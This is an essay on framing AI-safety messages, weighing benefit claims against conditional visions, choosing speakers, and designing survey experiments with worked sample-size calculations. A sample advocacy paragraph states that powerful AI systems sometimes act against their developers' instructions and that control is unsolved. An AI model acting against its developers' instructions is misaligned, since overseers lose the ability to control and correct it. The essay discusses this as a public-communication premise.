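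Mentioning AI's benefits makes more sense when the writer is asking for something that would delay them. People can't judge a two-year testing rule without knowing what they would lose by waiting, and if a campaigner doesn't tell them, an opponent will. Benefits also belong in a message to people who assume that anyone worried about AI dislikes technology. A writer with nothing to request and no new result to report loses little by not mentioning benefits.

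### Who should speak

Baker believes that "the only group that can tell the AI industry's truth is the AI industry". Mint's *AI data centres are 'best thing' for working-class Americans* reports that he wants companies such as Google, Meta and Anthropic to publicize stories about workers and towns that have gained from data centers. Companies know most about their own products, but in Anthropic's survey, the public trusted independent experts almost three times as much as AI companies to make decisions about the technology.

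A trusted speaker doesn't necessarily persuade more people. In the energy experiment, a text that cited scientists worked about as well as one that cited a news article. But neither source was selling AI, so the result doesn't show that a text citing an AI company would work as well. Until someone tests this directly, the best way to choose a speaker is to consider what each one knows, stands to gain, and can promise.

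**A company** can publicly commit to holding back a system until outside testers approve it, and outsiders can later check whether it did. This gives readers something firmer than the company's opinion of the future. But they have reason to suspect both its optimism and its warnings. The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* points out that Amodei's post appeared as Anthropic prepared a stock market listing that backers expected to value it at $2 trillion. Ma likewise observes that Amodei and Altman had both softened their predictions about lost jobs as their companies approached a listing.

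David Sacks, the former White House adviser, is among those suspicious of warnings. He accuses Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that only it can easily follow. Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favor smaller competitors, often by exempting firms whose revenue or training spending is below a threshold. A company that publishes a conditional vision and asks for regulation should therefore state whom the rule would bind and how it would burden the company itself. Readers can weigh those details without judging anyone's sincerity.

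**An independent scientist** is better placed to describe the benefit. Fidji Simo, an adviser to OpenAI, complained after Amodei's post that people assume smarter models lead directly to cures and ignore the missing infrastructure. A cancer researcher could explain the missing steps with more authority and less at stake. She may know nothing about controlling AI systems, though, so someone else should vouch for that part of the message. If an AI company funds her laboratory, the text should say so, because readers who find out later may discount everything she said.

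**A public body** such as a drug regulator can explain what a safety test involves and what happens when a system fails it, so it is well suited to deliver a message that supports a law. But the distrust Amodei describes extends to governments as well as companies, and an agency whose political leaders have promised to win an AI race is not neutral about delay.

A cancer researcher, a regulator and a company can issue a joint statement in which each speaks only about what they know or control. If a hospital is about to test drugs that an AI system designed, for example, the researcher could describe the early results and the trials still to come, the regulator could explain which tests the system has not yet passed, and the company could commit to waiting for those tests. An organization can check whether this helps by showing the same text to different readers, attributed to different speakers.

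### One paragraph in three versions

The following invented paragraph about curing disease is a benefit-only message.

> Within ten years, AI could cure most cancers. It will design new drugs in days and find the right one for each patient. Children born today may never lose a parent to the disease.

Readers who believe the paragraph will probably become more hopeful about AI in medicine, as readers of the energy text did about AI and the environment. Some may also come to see AI as less dangerous. If someone then proposes a delay, the paragraph will have given these readers a reason to object but none to agree. Many readers may not believe the paragraph, because it names no drug, no trial and no one responsible for the forecast. If Amodei is right, it will remind them of advertising.

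A cautious editor might add a condition.

> If AI is safe, it could cure most cancers within ten years. It will design new drugs in days and find the right one for each patient. Children born today may never lose a parent to the disease.

The editor can now reply to critics that the text mentions safety, but readers learn almost nothing new from it. In a paragraph about medicine, "safe" could mean that the drugs have no serious side effects. Readers also can't tell from the sentence whether AI is already safe, and two sentences of unqualified promises follow it. This version would probably have much the same effect as the benefit-only message. Zvi made the same criticism of Amodei's essay, which states its condition once and then describes a world in which people have met it.

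The last version is a conditional vision.

> Within ten years, AI could help doctors cure some cancers that are fatal today, if the drugs it designs succeed in trials. But the most powerful AI systems sometimes act against their developers' instructions, and nobody yet knows how to prevent this reliably. Congress should make developers pass independent tests before they release such systems. The tests could delay some treatments by a year, and some patients cannot wait that long. Without the tests, we could lose control of the technology we hope will produce the cures. Ask your representative to support a testing law.

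Readers of this text are unlikely to conclude that developers have solved the problem. The second sentence also corrects the common belief that AI can only do what people tell it to do. The text includes a specific task for Congress and a small one for the reader, which matters because people in the climate studies were more engaged when they saw something they could do. It doesn't imply that one letter will decide the outcome.

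Telling people that a testing law could delay treatments for patients will probably lose a campaign some supporters, and the campaign might do better in a quick poll if it left this out. But people who back the law without knowing about the delay have not decided to accept it, so their support may disappear when an opponent mentions it. The number who still support the law after reading about the delay is a better measure of the priority people give to safety.

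Research on mental contrasting suggests that the text could also discourage people who conclude that nobody will ever solve the problem. An honest writer can reduce this risk by describing an achievable task. For example, developers know how to let outsiders test a system before release, even if they may not know how to guarantee control of it.

Bender and Hanna would still object that the paragraph makes AI sound powerful. The best answer is to cite benefits that people can check. Fast Company mentions tools that help doctors detect cancer early and the protein structure prediction research that won a Nobel Prize in 2024. These examples also help separate the benefits of existing tools from those that require more powerful systems. A rule on future systems won't take away a tumor-finding scanner that a hospital can already use, and the text should explain this.

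### Working out what a delay would cost

The one-year delay in the conditional vision is made up, and a real message needs an estimate instead. Simo's point about missing infrastructure suggests that people could lose less by waiting for a model than they assume.

Suppose researchers need a better AI model and a large collection of patient data before they can design a treatment. The model would be ready in one year and the data in three. A testing rule that delays the model by a year would not delay the treatment, because the researchers would still be waiting for the data. If the data would be ready in six months instead, the same rule would delay the treatment by a year.

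Simo said that training data and infrastructure were a bigger bottleneck than regulation. She works with an AI company and was giving her opinion, so a writer should ask medical researchers whether this is true of a particular disease. Their answer can strengthen or weaken the argument for a testing rule, and it will be more useful to a legislator than a general statement that safety and progress go together.

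### Signs that a message has failed

A message can fail because it alarms people without giving them anything to do. Anthropic ran a television advertisement called "There's hope in hard questions". By Gioino's description, it opened on a burning house, then showed facial recognition, a person sleeping in the street and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people can trust AI. Altman wrote that he had taken it for satire. Gioino thinks general viewers remembered only that AI companies were bringing about a dystopia. She cites no survey of viewers, but Anthropic could have checked by asking some of them what they remembered and what they thought should happen next.

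| Failure | Sign in readers' answers | Change to make |
|---|---|---|
| They think developers have solved the problem | Asked what remains to be done, they mention only drug trials | State that the control problem is unsolved, and repeat it near the end |
| They can't tell what "safe" means | Different readers describe different conditions | Name the test that a system must pass |
| They take the promise for advertising | They ask who paid for the text | Use a benefit they can check, and name the funder |
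| They are frightened but see nothing to do | They remember the danger but can't say who should act | Name one decision and the people who can make it |
| They like the rule only while it seems free | Support collapses when a question mentions delayed treatments | State the delay in the text |

An organization can look for these signs in a few dozen short interviews. Before its large surveys, the FrameWorks Institute interviewed 50 people one-to-one over Zoom, asking them open questions about AI and then showing them draft messages. A writer could do the same and then ask each person to explain the text in their own words. Fifty interviews can't measure a small change in opinion, but they can expose a common misreading. If 6% of readers like those interviewed wrongly concluded that the control problem was solved, the chance that none of the 50 did so would be under 5%.

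### Testing the message in an experiment

A survey experiment can then measure whether the message changes what people would give up. Researchers need to assign participants randomly to four groups. One reads no text, one reads the benefit-only message, one reads the conditional vision, and one reads only about the risks and the proposed tests. Everyone then answers whether safety should come before growth in AI development.

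The three texts should be about equally long, so that length alone can't explain a difference in results. The benefit-only paragraph above is much shorter than the conditional vision, so researchers would have to add neutral sentences to it, for example on how drug trials work. They can borrow some methods from the FrameWorks Institute, such as its minimum reading time and random question order. The institute also removed people who finished in less than a third of the median time. Here, people with no text to read will finish sooner, so a single cutoff on total time could remove more of them than of people in the other groups. Researchers should instead base the cutoff on the time people spend on the questions.

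The number of people depends on the smallest change worth detecting. In Anthropic's survey 44% put safety above growth, so suppose the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 40%. They accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and they want an 80% chance of finding the fall if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, the number needed in each group is

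n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% level in a two-sided test and 0.84 from the 80% power. The square of their sum is 7.84. The expression in square brackets measures how much answers vary by chance, and here it is 0.44 × 0.56 + 0.40 × 0.60, or 0.4864. The shares differ by 0.04, and the square of that is 0.0016. So n is 7.84 × 0.4864 ÷ 0.0016, or about 2,400 people in each group and 9,600 altogether.

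With 1,200 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only falls of about 5.6 points or more and rises of about 5.7 or more. The smallest detectable change shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so small effects require very large samples. Detecting a fall of two points would take about 9,600 people in each group.

Researchers also have to decide in advance which groups they will compare. The three most important comparisons are the benefit-only message against no text, the conditional vision against the benefit-only message, and the conditional vision against the risk text. Each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. To keep the overall chance at or below 5%, researchers can divide the 5% by three for each comparison. This raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.39 and the required sample to about 3,200 people in each group.

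An organization that can afford only 4,800 participants would do better to run two groups of 2,400 than four groups of 1,200. If it has already decided to mention benefits, one group should read the benefit-only message and the other the conditional vision. The organization will learn which text to use, but not whether saying nothing would have been better.

The 44% needs checking, because Anthropic let people choose three proposals from a list. A plain yes-or-no question would probably give a different baseline. The researchers could measure that baseline in a pilot with a few hundred people, then repeat the calculation.

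The survey should also ask people whether they would accept a one-year delay in new cancer drugs to allow for safety tests, because "safety before growth" doesn't mention a lost treatment. It should ask whether they would pay taxes for safety research that delays nothing, and how likely they think developers are to solve the control problem. At the end, researchers could offer everyone a link for writing to their representative and count how many people in each group use it, since sending a letter takes more commitment than answering a survey question.

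### Asking again weeks later

A message is of little use to a campaign if its effect fades before people vote. To check whether the effect lasts, researchers should ask the same people the same questions about three weeks later, without showing them the text again.

Some participants won't return for the second survey. If 70% do, a group of 2,400 shrinks to 1,680, and the smallest drop the experiment can reliably detect grows from 4 points to about 4.8. To have 2,400 in each group at the second survey, the researchers would have to start with about 3,400. They should also check whether more people left some groups than others. If the risk text drove away those who found it upsetting, the remaining readers would no longer be comparable with the other groups.

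The effect may also shrink before the second survey. If a four-point drop has become a two-point drop, even the larger sample will probably be too small to detect it. Finding no effect in the second survey would therefore make a large lasting effect unlikely, but it wouldn't rule out a small one.

### What the results would mean

| Result on safety before growth | What it would support |
|---|---|
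| The benefit-only group falls below the group with no text | The critics, especially if the fall is still there weeks later |
| The conditional vision raises support above both no text and the risk text | Amodei's claim that people need hope as well as fear |
| The conditional vision does better than the benefit-only message but no better than the risk text | Stating the problem, with no sign that the benefits help |
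| The conditional vision does worse than the risk text | The critics' view that benefits weaken a warning, even with a condition attached |
| The groups hardly differ | Neither side, at least for a single reading |

The other questions help show whether a fall comes from complacency or impatience for the drugs. If readers reject only the delay, a campaigner could still ask them to support safety research.

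Finding no difference would also be useful. With 2,400 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference is about 2.8 percentage points, so an estimate close to zero would make a fall of more than three points unlikely. The writer could then choose between the texts on other grounds. One advantage of the conditional vision is that it tells readers more of the truth.

This design works for the general public but not for lawmakers. Congress has 535 voting members, and all the state legislatures together have fewer than 7,500, too few to fill the four groups even if all of them took part. Someone preparing a briefing for legislators has to interview them instead, or perhaps their staff. The most useful question would be which vote or amendment the member might change after reading the draft, because an answer such as "we should do more on AI" could equally mean faster development or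 stricter tests.
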